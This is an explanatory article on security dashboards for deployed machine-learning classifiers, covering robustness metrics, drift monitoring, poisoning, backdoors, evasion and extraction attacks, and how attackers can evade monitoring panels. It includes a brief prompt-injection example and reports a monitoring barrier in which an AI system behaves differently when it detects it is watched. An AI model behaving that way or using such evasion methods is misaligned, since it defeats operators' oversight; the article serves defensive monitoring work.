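# Security dashboards for machine-learning models: which metrics track robustness and what they miss

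## What is a security dashboard for a machine-learning model meant to show?

A security dashboard is a screen that shows measurements of a deployed machine-learning model to its operators, the people who monitor it and can investigate, restrict, retrain or withdraw it. The measurements include signs of attack and, on some dashboards, estimates of how well the model would withstand one. Operators need the dashboard because a failing model often keeps answering without an error message while more of its answers are wrong.

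Much of what a security dashboard shows comes from ordinary monitoring. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 studies and found that teams mainly monitor the data, the model's behaviour, the infrastructure it runs on, and responsible use, which includes fairness and privacy. Tools for tracking performance and changes in the data are the most mature. For security, the same measurements must also help detect attackers who are trying to avoid detection.

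### One classifier, from training to use

Suppose a company uses a model to classify network traffic. Each input is a flow, a summary record of one connection between two computers, with features such as its duration and the number of packets sent. The model labels each flow as benign or as one of several kinds of attack. The company trains the model on past flows with known labels, tests it on held-out flows, and then runs it on live traffic. Every few months, the company retrains the model on newer flows because the network has changed.

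The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, separates attacks on training from attacks on a model already in use. Poisoning is a training attack in which the attacker tampers with the training data to damage or steer the resulting model. Anyone who can send traffic to the company has some chance of getting flows into the next training set. Poisoning meant simply to ruin the classifier tends to be easy to see, because overall accuracy drops. Targeted poisoning changes the classifier's answers on only a few chosen inputs.

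Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. In the running example, the trigger might be an odd but harmless combination of packet counts, and any malicious flow carrying it would pass as benign. Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, built backdoors for this kind of model. Their attacker could tamper with the training data but not its labels or any other part of the training process. They used interpretability methods, which identify the features a model relies on, to design triggers that worked even when they poisoned very little of the training data. They also used a statistical model of traffic to make the triggers less conspicuous. As *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) points out, a backdoor leaves predictions on clean test data unaffected,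 so the company's pre-release test would look normal.

NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training, but it lists real cases. Attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam filter, and somebody submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to the VirusTotal malware service to make it misclassify that family. Both services kept updating their models on newly received samples, as the company does with its traffic classifier.

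Once the classifier is running, the obvious threat is an evasion attack, in which an attacker changes an input so that the model gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example. A malware author might pad the packets or slow the connection until the model classifies the flow as benign. Attackers who can only submit inputs and read the answers can still evade classifiers, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST.

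Attackers can also use queries for model extraction, which means copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers. They often want the copy for a further purpose, such as practicing evasion. If an attacker has a good copy of the traffic classifier, they can test evasion methods on it, and that practice leaves no trace in the company's logs.

Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads in order to redirect it. This is possible because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. If the company uses a language model to summarize suspicious connections, for example, an attacker could put a sentence in a web request telling the model to describe the connection as routine maintenance.

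### Four panels and a score

A typical dashboard has four kinds of panel. The accuracy panel shows how often the model is right. The dashboard in *AI Total* (2021), built for security models, splits this into the share of malicious items detected and the share of harmless ones flagged by mistake. The drift panel shows change over time in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. The attack panel shows measurements meant to reveal an attack on the model, such as a run of nearly identical queries from one address. The explanation panel shows which parts of an input, or which internal states, contributed to an output. The interface in *ContextBuddy* (2025), a study of how people investigate network alerts, uses Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its features, to show how much each feature pushed an alert towards or away from each class.

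Some dashboards, such as the research system SPATIAL (described in the next section), also show a robustness score, which estimates how well the model would withstand attack. The score can come from test attacks on the model or from properties of the model such as its gradients, which measure how sharply its output responds to small changes in the input.

Accuracy, drift and attack indicators are live signals, measured from the model's real traffic, and they bear on what seems to be happening now. A robustness score is about what would happen if someone attacked. Either can look good while the other looks bad, as with the traffic classifier.

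| | High robustness score | Low robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| Calm live signals | Traffic and accuracy are steady. When testers disguise malicious flows, the classifier still catches nearly all of them. | Traffic and accuracy are steady because nobody is attacking. When testers pad a few packets, most malicious flows get through. |
| Alarming live signals | Staff have switched to a new video-call service and the drift panel has turned red. Disguised flows still rarely get through in tests. | Strange probes are arriving from outside, and testers already know that padding works. |

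An operator who reads calm signals as proof of strength will miss the top right-hand case. In the bottom left-hand case, the score is also less reassuring than it looks, because it comes from test flows gathered before the switch to the new service and may no longer describe how the model performs on its current traffic. A backdoored classifier can have both calm signals and a good score, because the signals stay calm until the attacker uses the trigger and the tests may not include it.

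### Why a robustness score needs a threat model

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have. NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by similar criteria. The attacker's goal may be to make the model unavailable, make it give wrong answers, or extract private information. Their capabilities may include control over training data, labels or inputs at the time of use, or only the ability to submit queries. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what queries return, and a gray-box attacker falls somewhere in between.

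For evasion, a little notation shows why the score depends on all this. Take a test input *x* with the correct label *y*, and write *A(x)* for the set of altered versions of *x* that the threat model allows, with *x* itself included. Over *n* test inputs,

robust accuracy = (number of inputs *x* for which the model answers *y* on every member of *A(x)*) ÷ *n*.

If *A(x)* contains only *x*, the formula gives clean accuracy, the share of unattacked inputs that the model gets right. Enlarging *A(x)* can only lower the result or leave it unchanged. In an invented example, the classifier labels 95% of test flows correctly when nobody alters them, 80% when an attacker may change the timing by a tenth, and 20% when the attacker may also add packets. If a dashboard shows "robustness: 80%" without listing the changes the attacker could make, the operator can't tell what the number means.

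Choosing *A(x)* is harder for network traffic than for images. Much research on evasion concerns images, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly and still have an image. But a network flow cannot have a negative duration, and its packet and byte counts must agree. NIST describes two studies of security classifiers that both found that attacks carried over from image-like data produce impossible inputs. A score based on such inputs counts attacks nobody could carry out, and it may leave out easy ones, like sending extra packets, because they change the input by more than the set limit.

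Even when *A(x)* is fixed, testers usually cannot try every member of it. They run particular attacks instead, so the result depends on how good those attacks are. Researchers therefore ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face. Poisoning and extraction have to be described in other terms, such as the share of training data the attacker controls or the number of queries allowed. NIST complains that results are routinely impossible to compare because papers do not share assumptions or methods. Dashboard scores based on different threat models have the same problem.

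### How an attacker differs from ordinary failure

Suppose the classifier misses one malicious flow in a thousand. That rate holds if the misses come by chance, but an attacker who works out what a missed flow looks like can send it every time. Robustness measures this worst case, while clean accuracy measures the average case. NIST reports that models optimised for accuracy alone tend to do badly on robustness.

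The attacker can also choose inputs to evade the panels. The accuracy panel needs correct labels, which Naveed and colleagues note are often unavailable while the system is running. Teams therefore track changes in the inputs and in the mix of predictions instead. A few dozen malicious flows with unremarkable features, among millions of others, would barely change either measure.

Sources differ somewhat on how much drift detection could help detect attacks. Naveed and colleagues list malicious inputs as one kind of out-of-distribution data, meaning data unlike what the model saw in training. If that were always so, a good enough detector of unfamiliar inputs would also catch attacks. NIST says that adversarial examples may look unfamiliar or may come from the same distribution as the training data. It also cites two theoretical results that should lower expectations for an attack indicator.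 One shows that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly. The other is an impossibility result for detecting out-of-distribution inputs when they overlap with ordinary ones. Neither result rules out a detector that catches careless attackers, who may well be the majority.

NIST describes a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in the research literature. But the count excludes any adversarial pages that the detector had confidently passed as safe, which are the ones an operator would most want to know about.

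Ordinary failure and attack can also call for opposite responses. When traffic changes for innocent reasons, operators usually retrain the model on recent data, but during an attack, retraining can help the attacker. For example, operators often retrain the detectors that protect industrial control systems because the plant's normal signals shift over time. NIST describes how an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during the retraining period, so that the new detector accepts the real attack as normal.

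### What practitioners say is missing

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-4, is the most recent official survey of monitoring, and it finds gaps even where no attacker is involved. It draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal specialists, one with 26 outside specialists and one with 157 attendees. In all, about 200 outside experts took part. Reviewers sorted statements from the workshop notes, along with excerpts from 87 papers, by theme. The report focuses mainly on generative AI. It records what practitioners and researchers say they lack, but does not measure how often monitoring fails.

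Rao and colleagues arrive at six categories of monitoring:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operational: whether its service stays consistent
- human factors: whether it is transparent to people and its output is of high quality
- security: whether it is secure against attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws and rules
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing

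A security dashboard covers several categories on this list. Accuracy and drift fall under functionality, attack indicators and robustness scores fall under security, and explanation views arguably fall under human factors.

Several of the gaps affect what a panel can show. Ground truth, the correct answers against which to check a model, often arrives late, is expensive to obtain or never arrives. For the traffic classifier, nobody ever establishes what most flows were. Attendees also asked whether teams had set performance baselines, and called for thresholds to define how large a deviation should trigger a review. Without such a threshold, someone has to guess when a drift panel should turn red.

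Workshop attendees and the papers both described a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools. One attendee asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial products. Another said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," and there was similar uncertainty about how to respond to an anomaly. Attendees also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to get. Dashboards are prone to this because traffic volume is much easier to plot than the number of undetected attacks.

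Rao and colleagues list only one barrier specific to security, which is deceptive behaviour by the AI system. The system may act differently when it detects that it is being monitored. They treat incident and vulnerability reporting as a general problem that affects every category. They list no separate barrier for recognising poisoning, evasion or extraction in live traffic, although security took up a larger share of the papers they reviewed than of the workshop discussion.

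## How are these dashboards built, and what did a working example measure?

A dashboard can display only recorded data, so building one begins with logging. For every flow the traffic classifier handles, the company would save the features, the model's output, the time, the sender and the model version. If an analyst later identifies the flow, the company would add the correct label to the same record.

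### From log to panel

Separate programs turn the records into measurements. Flores (2024), in *AI Sensors and Dashboards*, calls these programs AI sensors, each measuring a single property such as accuracy, fairness or resilience. A drift sensor for the traffic classifier might compare the packet counts of the past hour with those in the training data.

Flores recommends splitting each sensor into two parts. A small piece of code inside the application sends a request, and a service on another machine does the calculation. This keeps heavy computation away from the machine that classifies traffic and lets the company replace a metric without changing the application. One sensor per property may not be enough, because a fault can enter at any step of building a model. For example, a team can check fairness in the raw data before training and again in the finished model's decisions.

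Somebody also has to decide how often each sensor runs. Flores points out that the risk of attack continues between model updates, so testing only when the model changes may not be enough. More frequent sampling uses more energy and can slow the application down, and the best rate remains an open question.

Requests from the sensors go to a gateway, a program that checks the sender's identity, passes each request to the right service and returns the result. The system then stores the result with its time and the model version. An operator needs this history to tell whether a reading is unusual, or whether it changed because someone retrained the model. Readings that cross a threshold raise an alert, and the front end draws the charts.

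The monitoring system is itself a target. Its sensors need access to the model and often to its training data, so someone who breaks in may gain the knowledge of a white-box attacker. Flores suggests protecting the calculations with encryption or secure hardware, which requires extra computing. Letting people adjust the model through the dashboard adds another risk, since a careless or malicious adjustment could introduce a backdoor.

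### What existing dashboards show

AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Dashboard* is a commercial product built around live signals. It lists all the models in a customer's account and shows the state of four monitors for each:

- data quality, which compares live inputs with the training data
- model quality, which compares predictions with correct answers
- bias drift, which looks for changes in the data that could bias the predictions
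- feature attribution drift, which compares how the features rank in importance in training data and in live data

Customers set the thresholds themselves. The dashboard lists each monitor as unscheduled, switched off or "OK", or shows when it last raised an alert. "OK" means that recent checks did not find enough violations to trigger an alert, though they may have found some. The dashboard also shows a risk rating of low, medium, high or unknown, which the customer chooses to describe how much harm the model's mistakes could do to the business. An operator might mistake this rating for a robustness score. None of the four monitors tests the model by attacking it.

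Google's Model Armor is closer to an attack panel. It screens a language model's prompts and responses. According to Google Cloud, its dashboard shows how many interactions the system has analysed, flagged and blocked, and charts violations over time. Separate counters cover prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its rules), malicious web addresses, sensitive data and harmful content. The blocked count applies only where the customer has turned on blocking. Customers must also turn on logging to trace a spike in the chart to its log entries. The counts include only what the filters recognise.

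*NeuralSentinel* (Echeberria-Barrio, Gorricho and colleagues, 2024) describes a research tool built to let people without expertise attack and defend a neural network. The tool has no live traffic. The user loads a model, picks one of three attacks and sets its strength. They can also pick a defence, such as training the model on attacked examples or keeping a record of past inputs to spot someone submitting many similar ones.

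An impact view then shows the original input, the altered input and the difference between them. It also reports the model's accuracy before and after the attack, the similarity of the altered images to the originals, and a grade from 0 to 1, which is higher for attacks that fool the model with little visible change. A grade near 1 means a very effective attack, and so a bad result for the model. Another view lists the neurons whose activity differs most between two classes. In one example, a neuron was active for 73% of the images in one class and 20% in the other. The tool tracks these neurons as the attack grows stronger.

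Few tools of this kind included attacks in 2023. That year, *A deep learning anomaly detection framework with explainability and robustness* (Nguyen, Bouaziz and colleagues) compared the researchers' own Montimage AI Platform, which detects malicious traffic, with Shapash, explainerdashboard and DataRobot. The other three tools all offered explanations, but only the Montimage platform had built-in attacks and defences. Other programs can retrieve a model's accuracy, or the impact of a named attack on that model, from the platform with a single request.

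### SPATIAL

SPATIAL came out of a European research project that also supported the Montimage work. *The SPATIAL Architecture* (Ottun, Marasinghe and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a proof of concept. It closely follows Flores's design. Each metric runs as a separate service behind Kong, an open-source gateway. One service computes SHAP explanations, which are based on Shapley values, and others use different methods to estimate which parts of an input mattered. Another service measures the impact of attacks, and another trains models and reports their accuracy.

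Ottun, Marasinghe and colleagues' *SPATIAL* (2024), a shorter demonstration paper, describes how someone uses the system. The user logs in, states their role, and uploads a dataset or a finished model. The dashboard sends the upload to the services and displays the results as charts or text. A language model can reword the text to suit the user's expertise. If the user changes the data or the model, the dashboard can show the old and new versions side by side.

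This is closer to an inspection before release than to monitoring live traffic. The two trials in *The SPATIAL Architecture* also used saved datasets, which the researchers attacked themselves. They therefore knew exactly when an attack happened and how large it was, which an operator normally doesn't know.

### Detecting falls with poisoned labels

The first trial concerned a phone app that detects when an elderly person falls and calls for help. Ottun and colleagues trained five models to tell falls from everyday activities, using a public dataset of 11,771 acceleration samples from 30 people. The samples covered eight types of fall and nine everyday activities. Before any attack, two neural networks and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, each reached 97% accuracy. A single decision tree reached 90%, and logistic regression, the simplest model, reached 73%.

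The attacker in this trial could change the training labels but knew nothing about the models. The attack flipped labels at random, so some falls were labeled as ordinary movement and some ordinary movement as falls. Ottun and colleagues tried flipping rates from 1% to 50%, retrained the models at each rate, and tested them on clean data.

Average performance across the five models fell from 90% to 75%. The three best models lost little when the attacker flipped up to 5% of the labels. Beyond that, the random forest was the most robust, with 93% accuracy when 30% of the labels were flipped. At 40%, its performance dropped so far that Ottun and colleagues considered it unusable.

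The 75% figure is puzzling. Flipping a random half of the labels in a two-class problem makes them uninformative, so a model trained on them should do about as well as chance. Perhaps the procedure left some of the selected labels unchanged, or the average covers several poisoning rates. The downward trend is safer to rely on than the end point.

The random forest's good result may also depend on the labels being flipped at random. Scattered errors partly cancel out when many trees vote. If an attacker relabelled only one type of fall, the errors would all be biased in the same direction, and voting would help much less.

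Ottun and colleagues also tested whether explanations could reveal the poisoning. For one of the neural networks, they took each fall in the clean test data and found the five samples most similar to it. They then measured how far the SHAP explanation of the fall lay from the explanations of those neighbours:

SHAP dissimilarity is the mean distance between a test fall's explanation and the explanations of its five nearest neighbours, averaged over all test falls.

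A model that has learned a consistent rule should rely on similar features for two nearly identical falls. Wrong labels lead it to learn exceptions, so its explanations for similar cases should become less alike. The measure rose with the poisoning rate, and Ottun and colleagues suggest treating a rise as a reason to investigate.

It is less clear what an operator could do with a single reading. The researchers had an unpoisoned model for comparison, but an operator whose training data was poisoned from the start has no such baseline. Random label flips also look like careless labelling, so a high value would not be evidence of an attack. And since the flips reduced accuracy on clean test data, an operator with such data would already see the drop on the accuracy panel. The measure would be more valuable if it also rose for backdoors, which do not reduce accuracy on clean data, but neither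 trial included one.

### Classifying traffic under attack

The model in the second trial resembles the company's traffic classifier, except that it identifies what a user is doing online. Ottun and colleagues reduced 2.15 gigabytes of recorded traffic to 382 labelled traces: 304 of web browsing, 44 of video and 34 of interactive use. The experiment used 279 traces for training and the other 103 for testing. *From Opacity to Clarity* (Sandeepa, Senevirathna and colleagues, 2023) had already described the experiment and given formulas for its metrics.

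For evasion, the attacker knew everything about the neural network and used the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. This attack works out how the model's error would change if each feature rose slightly, then moves every feature by a small step in the harmful direction:

*x′* = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ *L*(*x*, *y*)).

Here *L* is the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is, and ε is the size of the step. The formula doesn't keep the result realistic. For example, it could raise the shares of both TCP and UDP packets until they add up to more than 100%.

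The other two models, LightGBM and XGBoost, combine many decision trees. Gradient attacks such as FGSM cannot target decision trees directly, as *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) notes. Sandeepa and colleagues therefore made 103 altered traces to attack the neural network and reused them on the tree models, because adversarial examples that fool one model often fool others.

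| Model | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Error rate after attack | Reported impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 96% | 71% | 29% | 29% |
| LightGBM | 94% | 72% | 28% | 28% |
| XGBoost | 94% | 54% | 46% | 45% |

Web browsing makes up 304 of the 382 traces, so a program that always answered "web" would be about 80% accurate, provided the test set has the same mix. Before the attack, the three models beat that program by only 14 to 16 points. After it, they all do worse. A model can also fail on the rarer activities and still have high overall accuracy. The test set probably held about nine interactive traces, and a model that got all of them wrong could still score 91%.

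SHAP explanations of the neural network changed too. For web browsing, the importance of the share of UDP traffic fell by about 16%, while that of TCP almost doubled. Ottun and colleagues concede that such a change does not show what caused it or how much performance has suffered, so they added the impact and complexity metrics.

### What the impact metric counts

Sandeepa and colleagues define the impact of an evasion attack as the share of altered inputs for which the model's answer changes:

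impact = (number of altered inputs *x′* for which *F*(*x′*) ≠ *F*(*x*)) ÷ (number of altered inputs),

where *F*(*x*) is the model's answer to *x*. The correct label does not appear in this formula. If the model was wrong before the attack and gives a different wrong answer afterwards, that counts towards impact. A wrong answer that stays the same does not.

The published figures seem to count every error on the altered inputs, including errors the model made without any attack. They match the error rate after the attack exactly for two models and to within one point, or about one test item, for XGBoost. The formula would produce that match only if the attack corrected about as many wrong answers as it left unchanged. This is possible with so few mistakes to begin with, but counting every error is a simpler explanation.

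*Evaluation Metrics*, in the documentation for HEART, a library for testing models against attacks, separates performance on all attacked samples from performance on those the model originally got right. The accuracies above correspond to 99 correct answers out of 103 for the neural network before the attack and 73 after it, a net loss of 26, or 26% of the original 99. The same calculation gives 24% for LightGBM and 42% for XGBoost.

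The correction is small because these models made few mistakes before the attacks, and it doesn't change the ranking. It would matter a great deal for a weaker model, such as the logistic regression from the fall-detection trial, which was 73% accurate. If impact meant the error rate, an attack that changed nothing on that model would score 27%, almost as much as the real attack on the neural network.

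Ottun and colleagues call XGBoost 17% more vulnerable than the other models, but its impact is actually 17 percentage points higher than LightGBM's, or about 1.6 times as high. With 103 test items, that difference is probably more than chance, but the neural network and LightGBM differ by only one item. The ranking is also based on only one set of altered traces, made at one strength.

Testing a model at only one attack strength can be misleading. In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026), researchers shifted the features of malicious flows towards those of benign traffic by increasing amounts. They scored XGBoost by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The score fell from 0.997 to 0.619 at a strength of 0.2, rose to 0.820 at 0.4, and fell again to 0.655 at 0.7. A dashboard that tested only at 0.4 would miss the larger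 drop at 0.2.

Attack settings can also distort the result. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) investigates why an attack called PGD had done less damage than FGSM to a neural network for security data. PGD repeats FGSM in small steps, so it should be at least as strong. A controlled experiment traced the discrepancy to attack settings poorly suited to the scaled data. The paper also reports a robustness index and a score for changes in SHAP explanations, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and extends the tests to random forests and XGBoost.

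### What the complexity metric counts

Complexity is supposed to measure the attacker's effort, so a high value should mean the model is hard to attack. For evasion, Sandeepa and colleagues define it as total processor time multiplied by the number of adversarial samples. If the total already covers all the samples, the multiplication counts them twice. The reported value is 37.86 microseconds for each of the three models.

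The values are identical because the researchers generated the attack only once, on the neural network. For LightGBM and XGBoost, complexity therefore contains no information about the model. Processor time is also a poor guide to the effort evasion takes in practice. This attacker started with complete knowledge of the neural network. Getting that knowledge would probably take far longer than 38 microseconds, and so would turning an altered row of numbers into packets that a real computer could send.

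HEART recommends reporting the damage as a function of the attacker's effort, such as the size of the change or the number of queries. This would also suit tree models. The tests in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* used HopSkipJump, a black-box attack that works on both decision trees and neural networks because it needs only the model's predictions. A dashboard could count the queries such an attack needs for each model, which could give the models different scores.

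For poisoning, both metrics have the same names but different definitions:

impact = (error after poisoning − error before) ÷ error before

complexity = poisoned data ÷ all training data, including the poisoned data.

Dividing by the original error makes accurate models look more fragile. If poisoning raises the error from 4% to 8%, the impact is 1. If it raises the error from 27% to 31%, the impact is about 0.15, although the error rises by four percentage points in both cases. Unlike evasion impact, poisoning impact can also exceed 1, so a panel labelled only "impact" could mislead anyone who compares the two.

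Ottun and colleagues report that impact and complexity both increased with the level of poisoning. The increase in impact is a finding, but complexity had to increase because it is the share of data poisoned, which the researchers chose. To make complexity informative about a model, they could measure the smallest share of poisoned data that causes a given amount of damage. Even this would miss some of the difficulty of an attack, since a few well-designed samples may take more skill to produce than thousands of random flips.

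In a subtler form of poisoning, the researchers used a generative model to produce synthetic traces that closely resemble real ones, and added them to the training data. Sandeepa and colleagues found that this had less impact than flipping labels and left the SHAP values similar to those of the clean model. That is hard to reconcile with the account by Ottun and colleagues, who mention synthetic data along with label flipping when they report that the SHAP values changed significantly. If Sandeepa and colleagues are right, the explanation panel changes under crude poisoning but may change little when the poisoned data resembles ordinary data.

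Nguyen and colleagues retrained their traffic detector with synthetic samples added and found almost no impact on its test accuracy. They concluded that the retraining had made the model more robust. The steady accuracy shows that the added data did no harm, but only an attack on the retrained model could show whether it had become harder to fool.

### Response times under load

Ottun and colleagues also checked whether the services could answer many requests at once, and Ottun (2025), in *Practical Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence with Human Oversight*, reports further tests. With up to 100 simultaneous users, the average response times were:

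| Request | Average response time |
|---|---|
| SHAP explanation | 0.23 seconds |
| LIME explanation (a similar method) | 0.24 seconds |
| Numerical metric, such as evasion impact | about 1.6 seconds |
| Chart of a metric | about 16.9 seconds |
| Simulated poisoning attack, with retraining | about 18 seconds |

Drawing a chart thus took about ten times as long as returning a number. Ottun saw no failed requests in the tests of the metric and explanation services. A privacy service had timeouts when it recalculated one of its settings for every request, but storing the value after the first calculation solved the problem. For images, LIME could not keep its response time below a second even with only 5 to 25 simultaneous requests, and the delay grew steadily with the number of users.

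Ottun and colleagues consider the delays for tabular data short enough for continuous monitoring, but they conclude that the analysis as a whole is too slow and resource-intensive for critical applications. If 100 requests are always in progress and each takes 0.23 seconds, the SHAP service handles roughly 440 a second. A busy network can produce more flows than that, so the company would have to explain only a sample of its traffic, which could easily miss a few malicious flows. Simulating attacks requires retraining the model, so it suits an occasional check better than a live panel.

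The load tests show that a dashboard can compute metrics of this kind and deliver them to many users. It is not yet known whether the metrics would remain reliable against an attacker who tries to evade them, because the attackers in both trials followed fixed procedures and did not try to keep the SHAP values or any other metric steady. An adaptive attacker who knew about the dissimilarity measure could look for poisoned data that damages the model without raising that measure.

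The trials also did not test whether operators make better decisions with the dashboard than without it. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues came a little closer with NeuralSentinel, which they let people use at a four-hour hackathon with 20 registered participants. Six of the 17 challenges involved the tool, and in one, participants tuned an attack on a model that detects cancer in medical images. They found the tool easy to use but wanted clearer charts and some training first. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues acknowledge that 20 people are too few for a full validation. The participants were also experimenting with attacks they had launched themselves, whereas an operator has to notice an unannounced attack, possibly after months without one. Flores expects that people may come to take a model's good behaviour for granted and rarely check the dashboard.

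## What can live accuracy reveal about an attack?

Live accuracy can show an attack only after someone finds out which answers were wrong. Even with perfect labels, a small attack barely changes overall accuracy.

### Four rates and a small attack

When a classifier labels flows as malicious or benign, each answer falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a malicious flow that the model flags, and a false negative (FN) is a malicious flow that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a benign flow that the model flags, and a true negative (TN) is a benign flow that it passes. The panel counts each group over a period such as a day and computes rates from the counts.

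In an invented example, the company's classifier handles 1,000,000 flows a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. On an ordinary day, it catches 950 of those and wrongly flags 2,000 benign flows. The next day, an attacker disguises 200 flows that the classifier would otherwise have caught.

| Rate | Formula | Ordinary day | Day of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) ÷ all flows | 99.795% | 99.775% |
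| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 32% | 27% |
| Recall | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 95% | 75% |
| False-positive rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Two hundred successful attacks among 1,000,000 requests lower accuracy by 0.02 percentage points. They can't lower it further, because each attack turns at most one right answer into a wrong one. Normal daily variation could easily be larger. The same attacks lower recall by 20 points because its denominator contains only malicious flows.

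Figures for each class can reveal even more. If all 200 flows came from a malware family that normally produces 220 flows a day, recall for that family might drop from 95% to 4%. But figures for small classes are noisy. For a family with five flows a day, a single miss changes recall by 20 points.

*Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) shows that overall accuracy can miss a large improvement in classification. Lee simulated a language-model provider's traffic, with 98% of sessions benign and the rest belonging to several types of abuse. A better rule for assigning sessions to types raised the F1 score, averaged over types with equal weight, from 0.295 to 0.489. Accuracy was no worse under the new rule, but an operator watching only accuracy would have had no reason to adopt it.

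### Late, missing and wrong labels

Recall is the most useful of the four rates for spotting evasion, but also the hardest to compute. Analysts investigate flows the model flags, so they learn which alerts were false. They rarely look at flows the model passed as benign, which include any successful evasion attacks.

Suppose the company treats every unreported flow as benign. The 200 disguised flows then count as true negatives, and the panel shows 99.795% accuracy, the same as the day before, and 94% recall.

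Lee's simulation also includes the labelling process. The simulated analysts typically take 14 to 90 days to confirm a verdict. They identify only 10% of sessions involving distillation, a form of model extraction, with a median delay of 90 days. Lee set these numbers by hand, so they are assumptions about how such teams work. Lee scored the detector by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises both rates across all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. The detector scored 0.993 against the true labels and 0.313 against the noisy labels that a working team would have. The noisy labels made a good detector look poor, whereas bad labels in the traffic example hide failures.

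Real malware labels have similar problems. VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products, can take months or years to flag a malicious file, according to *Marked for Disruption* (2021). Its verdicts also change as vendors update their products and VirusTotal adds or removes scanners. *Maat* (2020) warns that a rule that labels a file malicious when a set number of scanners flag it can therefore go out of date.

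The scanners' votes aren't independent either. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) reports that vendors widely copy each other's labels, based on daily rescans of 14,000 malware samples for over a year. Ten matching verdicts may come from only two or three investigations.

### How Sophos separated model failure from data failure

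*AI Total* describes a dashboard that the security company Sophos built to handle labels like these. The company's models detect malicious files, web addresses and emails. Sophos labels each item using internal evidence, such as reports from running a file in isolation, and a weighted vote of outside vendors. It revises the labels as it learns more, so the dashboard's figures for a past date can change.

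The first tab shows the model's recall and false-positive rate, overall and over time, alongside other vendors' rates. Users can adjust the decision threshold and see how both rates change. A red border marks any detection engine (a model or a vendor's product) that has scanned too little of the data for its rates to be reliable.

Comparing engines is difficult because they don't all scan the same files. Users can set the share of engines that must have scanned a file before it counts. Setting this to 100% makes the comparison fair but may leave few files to compare. At 0%, every file counts, but each engine's results may come from different files.

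A second tab tracks data volumes, missing labels and missing inputs. The third breaks down detections by malware family and file type. In one screenshot, the model caught only 13% of 1,044 samples from one trojan family.

Sophos describes two cases in which the dashboard helped. In one, recall for the Microsoft Office model suddenly dropped, and a red border showed that the model had not scanned all its files. The second tab showed a surge of incoming files, mostly Excel, and the third showed that most of the missed malware was also in Excel files. Many of the new files were malformed. When the team excluded Excel files, the model's performance looked normal again. In the other case, a PDF model did badly on one malware family because the system was giving it compressed archives as if they were PDFs, and the team fixed the parser.

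This way of working helps a company decide which team should fix a problem, but it could also hide an attack. Attackers can deliberately create malformed files that a scanner can't read. *AI Total* gives no sign that anyone did this with the Excel files. If someone had, filtering out the files would have returned the chart to normal while the malware kept getting through.

Because Sophos labels files by vendor vote, it may label a new malicious file benign if most vendors miss it. A Sophos model that also misses the file is then scored as correct, and one that catches it appears to have raised a false alarm. Users can, however, download apparent false alarms from the dashboard and send them to threat researchers.

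### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods use the model's confidence to estimate accuracy before any labels arrive. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced one called average thresholded confidence, or ATC. Suppose the traffic classifier is right on 95% of a labelled validation set. ATC finds the confidence level that 95% of those flows exceed, say 0.62. If 91% of live flows exceed 0.62, ATC estimates live accuracy at 91%. In tests on image and language datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

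Confidence-based performance estimation, or CBPE, can also estimate precision and recall. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, assume that the model is calibrated, meaning that 70% of the flows it gives a 0.7 probability of being malicious really are malicious. If *s* is that probability for a given flow, then:

- expected true positives = sum of *s* over flagged flows
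- expected false positives = sum of (1 − *s*) over flagged flows
- expected false negatives = sum of *s* over unflagged flows
- expected true negatives = sum of (1 − *s*) over unflagged flows

For example, if the model flags 10 flows, each with a predicted attack probability of 0.9, and passes 100 flows, each with a probability of 0.01, CBPE estimates 9 true positives, 1 false positive and 1 false negative. Estimated precision and recall are both 90%.

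Kivimäki and colleagues tested CBPE on eight tabular datasets. On data similar to the training data, its average error for accuracy was at most 0.41 percentage points. On shifted data the error was usually a few points or less, but CBPE failed severely on one dataset, where true accuracy fell from 94.2% to 58.6%. The estimate was 31.6 points too high, so an operator would have seen accuracy of about 90%.

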